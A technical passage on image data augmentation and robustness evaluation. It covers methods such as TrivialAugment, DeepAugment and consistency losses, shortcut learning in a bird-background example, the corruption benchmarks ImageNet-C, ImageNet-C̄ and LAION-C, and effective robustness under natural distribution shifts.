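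In their experiments, accuracy rose with M up to a point and then fell. The best M was higher for larger networks, which fits the idea that larger networks need more distortion to stop them memorising. It was also higher for larger training sets, which is more surprising because models memorise small sets most easily. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that strong distortion obscures the signal when there are few images. A value of M tuned on a smaller network or training set will probably be too low for the full run.

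*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) removed even those two numbers. It applies one random operation to each image, at a random strength from 0 to 30. It reached 78.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.6% for RandAugment, and 84.3% on the 100-class version of CIFAR, compared with 83.3%. Müller and Hutter estimate that tuning RandAugment takes between 4 and 80 times the compute of a single training run, while TrivialAugment needs no tuning. TrivialAugment is therefore a sensible default for ordinary accuracy, and its results cast doubt on how much the compute-heavy searches had contributed.

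None of this tuning can detect a shortcut, because the shortcut also helps on the held-out images. In the bird photographs, a setting that stopped the model from using the background might even score lower on those images than one that didn't.

Fast AutoAugment, a variant of AutoAugment that needs less compute, has a related weakness. It searches for perturbations that an already trained network still classifies correctly, assuming that these preserve the label. A network that relies on the lake would misclassify the bird if it were pasted onto a forest, so the search would reject an edit that the training data should include.

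### DeepAugment

Rotations and colour changes are a narrow set of distortions. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) create stranger ones with DeepAugment, which passes each photograph through a neural network that outputs another image. They use one network built to compress images and another built to sharpen them. Without modification, either network would return roughly the same picture.

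DeepAugment distorts the network's weights before the pass, using a random subset of operations such as setting some weights to zero or reversing their sign. During the pass, it also distorts the signals between layers, for example by flipping them. The output image has odd textures and colours, but the object is still recognisable in the paper's examples. In the paper's pseudocode, the weights get a new set of distortions with probability 0.05 before each image, so one set lasts for about 20 images on average, while the signal distortions change for every image.

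The procedure is slow because it processes images one at a time, so the researchers saved the distorted copies and trained on them together with the originals. As a result, the model trains on the same copies in every epoch. A variant called Noise2Net avoids this by using a small network with random, untrained weights. Each of its four blocks computes x + ε·f(x), where f is a random layer and ε, between 0.375 and 0.75, sets the strength of the distortion. Because Noise2Net processes a whole batch at once, it can make new copies throughout training.

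| Method | What it draws at random | What the user still decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AugMix | Operations, strengths, chain lengths, mixing weights | The list of operations, λ |
| RandAugment | Which N operations to apply | The list, N and M |
| TrivialAugment | One operation and its strength | The list and the range of strengths |
| DeepAugment | Distortions inside the network | The network, the distortions, whether the object survives |

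With all four methods, the user must decide what the model should ignore. The standard lists of augmentations include no edit that replaces the water behind a waterbird with land, and DeepAugment changes the texture of both the lake and the bird. A user who wants to vary the background has to add that edit.

### Average loss and the consistency term

The usual objective is the average loss over the original and its altered copies. With one copy x̃, whose label is ỹ (normally the same as y), it is

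½ ℓ(x, y) + ½ ℓ(x̃, ỹ).

A consistency term adds λ·D(x, x̃) to the loss, where D measures how much the model's outputs on x and x̃ differ. The Jensen–Shannon term in AugMix is one example. Developers of language models use similar terms to compare outputs on prompts with and without a misleading cue.

It may seem that the average loss already does this job, since a model that gives the right answer to both versions also gives them the same answer. A small calculation shows where the two come apart. Suppose the model has to predict a number y, with mean 0 and variance 1. The core attribute c is y plus independent noise, also of variance 1. The shortcut s equals y exactly in the training data, so it is the better predictor there. The model's prediction is a·c + b·s. Each altered copy keeps y and c but replaces s with an unrelated random number of the same variance. With squared error, unlimited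 data and D as the squared difference between the two predictions, the best weights are:

| Training | Weight on core attribute, a | Weight on shortcut, b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Originals only | 0 | 1 |
| Originals and copies, average loss | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| The same, with a consistency term, λ = 1 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| The same, λ = 10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Copies only | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the average loss, the model keeps some weight on the shortcut because the shortcut still works on half of the examples. The consistency term penalizes that weight. Leaving out the originals would have worked just as well here, with no λ to tune, so the term is useful mainly when the originals have to stay in training, perhaps because the copies look artificial. The term can also be computed on unlabeled images, since D doesn't involve y. It adds little when a flexible network already fits the labels almost perfectly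 on every copy, because the network's predictions then already agree.

If the perturbation doesn't change s, then D is zero for every value of b, so the choice of λ doesn't affect the result. A consistency term on flipped photographs therefore adds nothing to the loss of a classifier that uses only the background.

*Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (Huang, Halbe and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar advantage over the average loss in its own linear example, even with unlimited data. In AugMix, adding the JS term cut the error on corrupted small images from 13.1% to 11.2%, a smaller gain than the mixing itself gave.

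The term can also make the model worse. A model that gives every input the same answer has a D of zero, so a very large λ pushes training towards such a model. And if the perturbation changes the right answer, the predictions should differ. Huang and colleagues trained a model to tell 6s from 9s, using copies rotated by 180° with the label switched. With a term that compared the predictions directly, accuracy fell as λ grew, because the term rewarded the model for giving a 6 and its rotated copy the same answer.

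Their alternative compares the losses instead:

D = (√ℓ(x, y) − √ℓ(x̃, ỹ))².

This term penalizes any difference between the model's losses on the two versions, whatever their labels. Of the methods Huang and colleagues tried, only this one beat training without augmentation when the test digits were rotated by 45°. The square roots keep the term weak early in training, when both losses are large, and let it strengthen as the model learns the originals. When Huang and colleagues used the plain difference |ℓ(x, y) − ℓ(x̃, ỹ)| with a large λ, the model ended up guessing. Even with the square roots, the best λ ranged from 0.2 to 100 across their tasks, so users can expect to tune it.

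### Why small noise acts as a penalty on the gradient

For one simple perturbation, we can work out what the average loss rewards. Add random noise e to an input x, with mean 0 and variance σ², independently for each pixel. Let ∇f be the gradient, which records how much the model's output changes when each pixel changes. For small noise,

f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + e·∇f(x) + ½ eᵀHe,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Put this into the squared error and average over the noise. The terms with a single e average to zero, which leaves, up to order σ²,

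(f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y)·tr H,

where tr H is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. The last term disappears on average if f(x) is the mean of y for inputs like x, because the errors above and below cancel. Near such a solution, training on noisy copies is therefore almost the same as training on the originals with a penalty of σ²‖∇f(x)‖² for sensitivity to the pixels. For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the result is exact and the penalty is σ²‖w‖². Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, trace the study of augmentation as this kind of penalty back to a 1995 paper by Bishop.

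The penalty weights every pixel equally, which can favour the wrong attribute. Suppose a feature changes each of n pixels by h. Among linear detectors whose output rises by 1 when the feature is present, the one with the smallest penalty puts a weight of 1/(nh) on each pixel, and its penalty is σ²/(nh²). If the bill covers 100 pixels and the lake covers 10,000 with the same contrast, the penalty for detecting the lake is a hundredth of the penalty for detecting the bill. Adding noise to the bird photographs would then push a linear model towards using the background.

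A perturbation can instead target the background. If it moves the image a small random distance, with variance τ², along one direction v, the same derivation gives a penalty of τ²(v·∇f(x))², which depends only on the model's sensitivity along v. Replacing a whole lake is too large a change for this approximation, but it also penalizes only sensitivity to the change made.

### Which features the model learns first

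The penalty describes the result of training, at least for simple models. Shen and colleagues study the order in which a network learns features. In their example, a network learns to recognise cows, which mostly stand on grass. It may learn the grass first and then memorise the few cows in deserts, after which further training does little to teach it what a cow looks like. Blurring removes much of the fine texture of grass, which makes the grass harder to learn and the network more likely to learn what a cow looks like.

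Their theory makes this a race. Each input is a set of patches. One patch holds one of K useful features, such as a cow facing left or a cow facing right, and another holds strong random noise unique to that input. A network can get a training example right by learning its feature or by memorising its noise. The time needed for each is roughly proportional to

- 1/ρ for a feature that appears in a share ρ of the examples
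- n/σ^q for memorising the noise, where n is the number of examples, σ is the strength of the noise and q ≥ 3 depends on the network.

The network learns the feature first only if ρ is well above σ^q/n. Once it has memorised the remaining examples, the loss is small and learning nearly stops. Shen and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can therefore fit all its training data while learning only the most common feature. In one setting, examples with the rarer features make up half the data and the network gets nearly half of those wrong, so its error on new data approaches 25%. When augmentation turns each example into K versions, one for every feature, all the features become equally common. The network then learns them all, and its error is close to zero.

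The proof assumes that inputs have far more dimensions than there are examples, and it applies to the network at the moment it first fits the training data. It also assumes an augmentation that swaps the useful features for one another perfectly. Mirroring an image does this for left-facing and right-facing cows, but few other cases allow such an exact swap.

The argument for shortcuts is a sketch rather than a full proof. Early in training, the network learns a shortcut at a speed proportional to the difference between how often it appears in the two classes. In the bird photographs, water appears behind 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, a difference of 0.9. Flipping every photograph doesn't change this difference, but assigning backgrounds at random reduces it to zero, which removes the network's early tendency to rely on the background.

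#### A planted shortcut in cats and dogs

Shen and colleagues tested the idea on cat and dog photographs from CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels wide and high. They made one row of random pixel values and added it to a share p of the images, always in the upper half for cats and in the lower half for dogs. They trained a 20-layer network in three ways:

- with a fixed crop from the centre of each image
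- with random crops, which move both the planted row and the animal
- with the fixed crop, but with the planted row moved up or down by as much as two pixels in each epoch.

The test images had no planted row, so a network that had leaned on it would do badly.

When the rows were next to each other in the middle of the image, moving them made the cat and dog positions overlap. The row then carried little information about the class, and accuracy hardly depended on p with either kind of augmentation. When the rows were further apart, for example at row 9 for cats and row 22 for dogs, a shift of two pixels couldn't make their positions overlap, so a network could still have used the rule "upper half means cat" on every marked image. Even so, moving only the row improved accuracy on the clean test images. Random crops could improve it further, presumably because they also moved the animals.

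Even a perturbation that leaves a shortcut fully predictive can help by making the shortcut slower to learn, which complicates the earlier argument about coverage. The experiment shows that the networks learned more about cats and dogs. It doesn't show that they ignored the row, which would require testing them on cats with the row in the lower half.

Another experiment, by Shen and colleagues, suggests that augmentation doesn't help only by teaching invariance. They filled part of a 50,000-image training set with altered copies that stayed the same in every epoch. As long as at least half the images were originals, an altered copy helped nearly as much as a new photograph. Under that condition each original had at most one copy, which seems too few to teach a network a general invariance.

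### A worked pipeline for the bird photographs

For the 1,000 bird photographs, a developer might begin with the edit that matters most. With probability 0.9, a separate program cuts out the bird and pastes it onto a new background, chosen at random so that half are water and half are land. The image then goes through an ordinary pipeline:

```python
import albumentations as A

train = A.Compose([
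    A.HorizontalFlip(p=0.5),
    A.Rotate(angle_range=(-10, 10), p=0.3),
    A.RandomBrightnessContrast(p=0.5),
    A.OneOf([
        A.GaussianBlur(p=1.0),
        A.MotionBlur(p=1.0),
    ], p=0.2),
], seed=1, save_applied_params=True)
```

The last setting records which operations ran on each image, so the developer can look up the ones that produced the copies with the highest loss. About 1.4% of images have no operation applied (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8).

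The probability of the background edit needs the most thought. At 0.5, the background rule would still be right on 72.5% of training images, since it is right on 95% of the unedited half and 50% of the edited half. At 0.9, it would be right on only 54.5%. At 1.0, it would be no better than guessing, but the model would never train on a photograph with its original background.

To judge the strengths, the developer plots two losses after each epoch: one on the perturbed training images and one on unperturbed validation images, which the model doesn't train on. The patterns to expect are roughly these:

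| Setting | Training loss | Validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too weak | Falls almost to zero | Falls, then rises as the model memorises |
| About right | Falls more slowly | Keeps falling, and may stay below the training loss |
| Too strong | Stays high | Stays high |
| Label-destroying | Levels off and won't go lower | May look fine on average but gets worse for some classes |

A validation loss below the training loss is normal with augmentation because the validation images are easier. The last two rows are harder to tell apart. A larger network or more training should bring the training loss down if the perturbation is merely too strong, but won't help if it has removed the information that determines the label. Plotting the validation loss separately for each class is often the quickest check.

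A shortcut can hide this damage. Suppose the blur makes the bird unrecognisable in 20% of copies. If the backgrounds are random, the model can only guess on those copies, with a loss of 0.69 each (in natural-log units), which keeps the average training loss at about 0.14 or higher. Without the background edit, the lake still indicates the right answer on 95% of the blurred copies. By relying on the lake, the model can reduce the average loss to about 0.04, and the training curve looks normal. The lake also works on the ordinary validation photographs, so the developer needs another loss curve, for validation photographs with randomly assigned backgrounds.

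## Testing on corruptions the model was not trained on

The pipeline for the bird photographs blurs some training images and changes the brightness or contrast of others. Testing the classifier on blurred and darkened photographs shows whether the training took effect, but not how well the classifier would perform with fog or a scratched lens. Corruption benchmarks are supposed to measure performance on changes that were absent from training. Confirming that a change was absent is harder than computing the score, because a training perturbation can resemble a test corruption without sharing its name.

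### How ImageNet-C scores a model

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which became the standard test. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
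- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Write E(s, c) for the share of images the model gets wrong at severity s of corruption c. The corruption error is

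CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

An invented benchmark has only two corruptions, noise and brightness. On noise, AlexNet's errors at the five severities are 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100%, which add up to 450. Model A's are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80%, which add up to 300, so its CE is 300/450, or 66.7%. The table also includes brightness and a model B.

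| | Noise, summed errors | Brightness, summed errors | Plain average error | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 450 | 250 | 70% | 100% |
| Model A | 300 | 200 | 50% | 73.3% |
| Model B | 360 | 150 | 51% | 70.0% |

Model A makes fewer mistakes, but model B has the better mCE. AlexNet has a lower error rate on brightness, so each mistake on brightness adds more to mCE. It therefore helps to report both the error rate and mCE, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) does. The paper also notes that researchers have used slightly different versions of ImageNet-C. For example, the official images are lightly compressed JPEGs, but some researchers corrupt the images in memory without compressing them, which can change the results for fine-grained noise.

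Being more accurate in general also lowers a model's mCE. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, has an mCE of 76.7%, but it makes far fewer errors than AlexNet even on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative version that subtracts each model's clean error from its error on corrupted images, in both the numerator and the denominator. If model A has a clean error of 20%, noise raises its error by 40 points on average, compared with 46.5 for AlexNet. Its relative CE for noise is therefore 86%, much worse than its ordinary CE of 66.7%. By the relative measure, robustness hardly changed from AlexNet to the ResNets, and may have declined slightly.

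Neither version can reveal a shortcut that still works on corrupted images. None of the 15 corruptions replaces the background, so the classifier that uses only the lake could still have a very low mean corruption error (mCE). Corruption scores are also only weakly linked to performance on naturally shifted data.

### When training perturbations resemble the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions and ask anyone who does to say so. Designers of augmentation methods usually comply by removing the operations that appear in the benchmark, as the AugMix researchers did. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, gave the first systematic evidence that removing those operations isn't enough.

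In a small first experiment on CIFAR-10, several models were each trained with a single type of perturbation, with several altered copies of each image overlaid in the style of AugMix. The models were then tested on motion blur, which none of them had trained on. Models trained with geometric perturbations, such as shifts, did much better than a model trained on clean images, probably because overlaid shifted copies of an image look like motion blur. Models trained with colour changes did no better than the model trained on clean images.

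To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues use the last hidden layer of a classifier trained with only default augmentation. Write h(x) for the list of numbers that this layer computes for image x. The effect of a perturbation t is the average change it causes over 100 images:

f(t) = average of [h(t(x)) − h(x)].

They compute this effect for 100 random instances of a corruption and average the results to get a centre, m. They then draw 100,000 perturbations a from the augmentation method and keep the closest one:

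distance = smallest value of ‖f(a) − m‖.

They call this the minimal sample distance. Another experiment supports using the smallest value instead of the average. They trained models on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training had fallen almost to zero. An augmentation method can therefore prepare a model for a corruption even if only a few of the examples it produces resemble that corruption.

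The researchers then built 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine common operations, and trained a model with each. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and test error was above 0.6. Some resemblances are hard to guess from the names. For example, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, is close to frosted-glass blur because that corruption shuffles neighbouring pixels. The measure fails for brightness, perhaps because brightness varies so much between photographs that it is hard to capture in an average.

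#### Corruptions chosen to be different

If similarity explains the good scores, they should get worse on dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and selected the ten furthest from ImageNet-C, while keeping the average difficulty for an ordinary model about the same. They fixed the selection method before seeing how any augmentation method performed. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"), includes sparkles, checkerboards and ripple-like waves. The table gives the plain average error in per cent.

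| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | Gain over default on C | Gain over default on C̄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but AugMix keeps more than half of its gain on the new corruptions and Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. The DeepAugment models had different training settings, so their gains are rougher estimates. Five robust models that don't depend mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, which suggests that the new corruptions aren't simply harder.

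Similarity isn't the whole explanation, because training on stylised images, which look nothing like any of the corruptions, also gave a smaller gain on ImageNet-C̄. The average over ten corruptions is also sensitive to which ones are included. Without two of them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would score 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for default augmentation, so their gains would almost disappear.

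Mintun and colleagues suggest treating the perturbations as a data set. ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions, and many augmentation methods combine about ten basic operations. Both are tiny samples by machine learning standards, so researchers should hold back some dissimilar corruptions for a final test, as they do with photographs.

Testing on several sets of corruptions has since become more common, and it can change the conclusion about a method. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that keeps the early filters whose outputs change least under corruption and replaces the others with flipped and shuffled copies of those it kept. Adding it to AugMix improved the mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8% to 68.1% but worsened it on ImageNet-C̄ from 74.8% to 75.4%. In the same paper, TrivialAugment does better than AugMix on ImageNet-C (70.3% against 72.8%) but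 worse on ImageNet-C̄ (75.5% against 74.8%). A developer who compared the two on ImageNet-C alone would be choosing partly by how closely each method's augmentations resemble the corruptions in that test.

### When the training images come from the web

When a model is trained on hundreds of millions of web images, the developer does not know which perturbations it was trained on, because many of the images are already blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. For *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues searched LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images, and easily found pictures resembling those in ImageNet-C. A model trained on web images may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because its training data included similar images.

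Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions designed to be rare even on the web. To check this, they computed the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images are in a network's feature space. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The task is to sort the distorted photographs into 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair.

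| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Accuracy before training on it | Accuracy after | Best model against best person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | Rebuilds it from small pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% | Similar |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the image and its colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% | Similar |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it in bent vertical segments | 51.2% | 93.6% | Similar, but people win at the highest intensity |
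| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | Model far better |
| Stickers | Covers it with patches of other images | 24.6% | 67.4% | Model far better |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes alternate squares lighter and darker | 88.2% | 97.8% | Model far better |

The accuracy columns come from a check that the distorted images still contain enough information to identify the object. The researchers fine-tuned one large web-trained model on about 336,000 distorted images, and its accuracy rose by as much as 43 points, so the information was there. The increase also shows how much training a model on the test distortions can raise its score.

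Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, and also tested the chatbots GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of the images. For comparison, 19 people completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory, seeing each image for 2.5 seconds and then clicking on one of 16 icons. The best models matched or beat the best people overall, whereas a few years earlier people had been far ahead on this kind of test. Since the distortions were probably new to the models, this result is good evidence that large models now cope with some changes they have never trained on.

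The result doesn't show that the models rely on the object. Li and colleagues measured how often models and people made mistakes on the same images, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical mistakes. The score ranged from 0 to 0.4, much as it had for older models. They think the models use many cues at once, probably including the background. A model that can use either the bird or the lake will still classify the image correctly when a sticker covers the bird. This makes it more robust to stickers, but anyone who wants it to identify the bird still has the original problem, because it can answer from the lake alone.

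### Why augmentation still helps

Mintun and colleagues explain gains by the distance between a training perturbation and a test corruption. This doesn't explain why AugMix and DeepAugment help on corruptions they don't resemble. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) look instead at the distance between the altered copies and their originals.

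Their argument starts from a trade between inputs and parameters. Nudge an image by a small amount δ, and the model's output changes by about J_x·δ, where J_x records how the output responds to each pixel. Nudge the model's parameters by Δ, and the output changes by about J_θ·Δ. Whenever J_θ·Δ = J_x·δ, the two nudges have the same effect. Suppose training keeps the loss at zero for every image within a distance γ of an original. The loss must then also stay at zero for every setting of the parameters within a distance

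γ × (smallest stretch factor of J_x) / (largest stretch factor of J_θ)

of the trained one. Researchers call such a solution a flat minimum. Yoo and Yoon connect flatness to an upper limit on the error on shifted data. The limit is the error on the augmented training data, plus a term for how far the shifted data differ from the original data, plus a complexity term that shrinks as the minimum gets flatter.

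This guarantee is weak for corruptions. If every training image is clear and every test image is foggy, the difference term reaches its maximum of 1, and the theorem's upper bound on the error exceeds 100%. The theory also requires the augmentation to reach *every* image within the distance γ. AugMix draws about a dozen random numbers per copy, while a CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so the copies cover only a small part of that neighbourhood.

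The experiments offer more practical support. For each method, Yoo and Yoon measured the share of altered copies that stayed close to the original (within a pixel distance of 0.5 for CIFAR-100 and 40 for ImageNet) and the change in corruption error. PixMix blends photographs with fractals and similar patterns, and StyleAug repaints them in random styles.

| Method | Close copies, CIFAR-100 | Change in error, CIFAR-100-C | Close copies, ImageNet | Change in error, ImageNet-C |
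| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AugMix | 9.9% | −16.4 | 1.1% | −0.03 |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | −12.5 | 0.3% | −2.5 |
| PixMix | 0.1% | −23.9 | 0.5% | −7.9 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | +3.3 | 1.1% | −12.7 |
| StyleAug | 0% | +11.9 | 0.01% | +6.2 |

The methods with almost no copies near the original made the models worse. DeepAugment fits this pattern. It has hardly any close copies on the small images, where it does harm, and many on ImageNet, where it helps most. Yoo and Yoon also argue that more close copies bring larger gains, but their results don't support this. PixMix has about one-eightieth as many close copies as AugMix on CIFAR-100 and a much larger gain. On ImageNet, AugMix has as many close copies as DeepAugment but brought almost no gain. It is still sensible to keep some training copies only mildly altered, as AugMix does.

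#### Stylised synthetic images

StyleAug's poor results might suggest that style changes are a bad idea. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, got large gains from them by combining three ingredients:

1. They replace about half of the training photographs in each epoch with synthetic ones, drawn from a stock of a million images made by a generative model.
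2. They repaint some images of both kinds in the style of one of 1,000 paintings. An encoder network turns the photograph into a set of feature maps. The procedure then shifts and rescales each map so that its mean and spread match the painting's, and a decoder turns the maps back into an image.
3. They apply TrivialAugment, to all images or only to those they haven't repainted, depending on the data set.

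Accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-100 test images was 48.8% with none of the three methods, 52.0% with synthetic images alone, 62.3% with style changes alone and 65.9% with TrivialAugment alone. Using all three raised it to 71.6%, and raised accuracy on clean images from 77.4% to 82.4%. Changing the style of the synthetic images made them less realistic by the usual measure but more useful for training. Siedel and colleagues suggest that generated images have good shapes but flawed textures, which the style changes replace. They also leave the style of some images unchanged, which may be why style changes helped here but did harm in Yoo and Yoon's tests.

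The researchers also tested on dissimilar corruptions, where the gains were smaller. On CIFAR-100, the full method beat the baseline by 23.0 points on the standard corruptions and by 15.0 on the dissimilar ones. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the gains were 24.6 and 13.7 points. The smaller figures are the better guide to unfamiliar corruptions, because the standard set includes changes in brightness and contrast, which are also among TrivialAugment's operations.

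With longer training, added noise and erased patches, the method reached 93.5% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 74.9% on corrupted CIFAR-100, beating the previous best results. The evidence that it works comes only from small images, and the repainting makes each epoch take about 2.7 times as long. Adding AugMix's consistency term didn't help on CIFAR-100 and lowered accuracy on corrupted TinyImageNet by 2.9 points.

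### A procedure for testing with and without overlap

A developer who wants both the benefit of broad augmentation and an accurate measure of robustness can train the model twice. Efe and Temizel (2026) did this in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* for a system that inspects products for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. Their study illustrates most of the following steps.

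1. **Choose the test corruptions first, from the conditions of use.** On a production line, the lighting dims and cameras move. Efe and Temizel darkened test images by 20, 40 or 60%, or shrank them by 5, 10 or 15%. They avoided brightening and zooming in, which could erase or crop out a part and so change the correct answer.
2. **List the training perturbations that resemble them.** Names are a start, but the comparison should cover what the perturbations do to an image. Efe and Temizel listed zooming out and changes of brightness, and also contrast, tone and sharpening.
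3. **Train one model with the full list and another without the overlapping perturbations, keeping everything else the same.** The model without overlap provides the evidence of robustness. The developer may still prefer to deploy the other.
4. **Test both models on clean images, on each corruption separately and on a mixture.** The mixture matters because a system in use normally applies a single threshold to every image, whatever the lighting.
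5. **Add a set of dissimilar corruptions that played no part in any earlier choice.** For a model that started from web images, these should be as strange as LAION-C's, because nobody can remove the overlap from its original training.

The inspection results below are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a detector rates a random faulty product as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing scores 50%. CSAD and SALAD are two of the strongest existing detectors, and both rate a product partly by how far its image is from images of good products.

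| Detector | Clean images | Mixture of conditions | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efe and Temizel, all perturbations | 94.9 | 94.1 | 0.8 |
| Efe and Temizel, no overlap | 93.2 | 92.5 | 0.7 |
| CSAD | 97.7 | 68.1 | 29.6 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 62.3 | 34.1 |

The drop is just as small in the second row, where the detector was trained without darkened and shrunken images, so training on those images doesn't explain the small drop in the first row. The overlapping perturbations added 1.7 points on clean images and 1.6 on the mixture, so they made the detector more accurate in general but no more robust.

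Testing each condition separately also showed that the two older detectors fail differently. CSAD lost 22.7 points even when all the images shared one condition, so it had become worse at telling good products from faulty ones. SALAD lost only 10.8 points in the same test. Most of its total drop came from scores that shifted with the lighting and zoom, which a separate threshold for each condition could partly correct.

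Efe and Temizel don't claim to know why their system is so stable. One possibility they raise is that it learned from images of normal products alongside copies edited to show faults, with largely the same lighting and camera position. They acknowledge that the blur and noise that remained in its training may also have contributed. Their comparison can't separate these explanations because they ran CSAD and SALAD as released. Retraining those two detectors with the same blur and noise would show how much of the gap comes from augmentation.

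## Testing on data that shifted naturally

Corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C and LAION-C alter existing photographs with a program, which determines how the test data differ from the training data. If a developer uses the bird classifier in another country, the cameras, the vegetation and the look of the birds may change at once, and nobody has a full record of the differences. Testing for this requires unaltered, labelled photographs from the new setting. These cost more to collect than altered copies of existing photographs, and scores on them are easy to misread.

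### Comparing shifted accuracy with ordinary accuracy

As with corruption scores, a model can do better on naturally shifted data just because it is more accurate in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 78 networks trained on ImageNet in the standard way. They compared each network's accuracy on ImageNet's own test images with its accuracy on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. Every network did worse on the new photographs, and accuracy on the original test images predicted accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly (r² = 1.00). If an augmentation raises both scores only as much as this relationship predicts, it has made the model more accurate, but no more robust than other models of the same accuracy.

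Effective robustness measures how far a model lies above the line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) is the acc₂ expected of a standard model whose acc₁ is x. Taori and colleagues fit β to the standard models only. They first converted each accuracy x to its logit, log(x/(1 − x)), because the points lie closest to a straight line on that scale.

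A model can have a high ρ and still be worse than the one it replaces. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness,

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f),

where f′ is the model trained with some robustness method and f is the same model trained without it.

Suppose that, on the line for birds in a new country, the shift halves a model's odds of a right answer. A standard model that is right 75% of the time at home has odds of 3 to 1. Abroad, its odds fall to 3 to 2, so it is right 60% of the time. The table compares this model with two hypothetical models that a developer made from it using different augmentations.

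| | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected, β | ρ | τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No augmentation | 75% | 60% | 60% | 0 | |
| Model A | 80% | 67% | 66.7% | +0.3 | +7 |
| Model B | 60% | 55% | 42.9% | +12.1 | −5 |

Model A's augmentation raised shifted accuracy by 7 points, but any model with 80% ordinary accuracy would achieve nearly all of that gain, so shifted accuracy alone overstates the augmentation's effect on robustness. Model B loses just 5 points between the two tests but is worse than the original in both countries, so comparing only the drops would wrongly favor it. A model that stayed at 75% and scored 66% abroad would have gained 6 points on both measures.

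### Robustness to corruptions and robustness to new photographs

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The models included standard ones, 86 that used a robustness method, in many cases augmentation, and others trained on far more data. They calculated each model's effective robustness to corruptions and to several natural shifts, then checked whether the two were correlated.

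| Natural test set | Contents | How well ordinary accuracy predicts the score (r²) | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected like ImageNet's | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in many scenes | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Single video frames | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust | Single frames from YouTube videos | 0.83 | 0.52 |

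The correlations in the last column exclude the standard models. For the two sets of photographs, a good corruption score is weak evidence of robustness. The correlations for video frames are moderate, possibly because video and the corruptions both involve compression and blur, though Taori and colleagues do not determine the cause.

One of their models shows that a trained invariance can be narrow. Its developers had trained it on images with altered colour saturation, and it lost only 1 point of accuracy when saturation changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. When the test counted only the worst result from several nearly identical video frames, it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the ordinary network.

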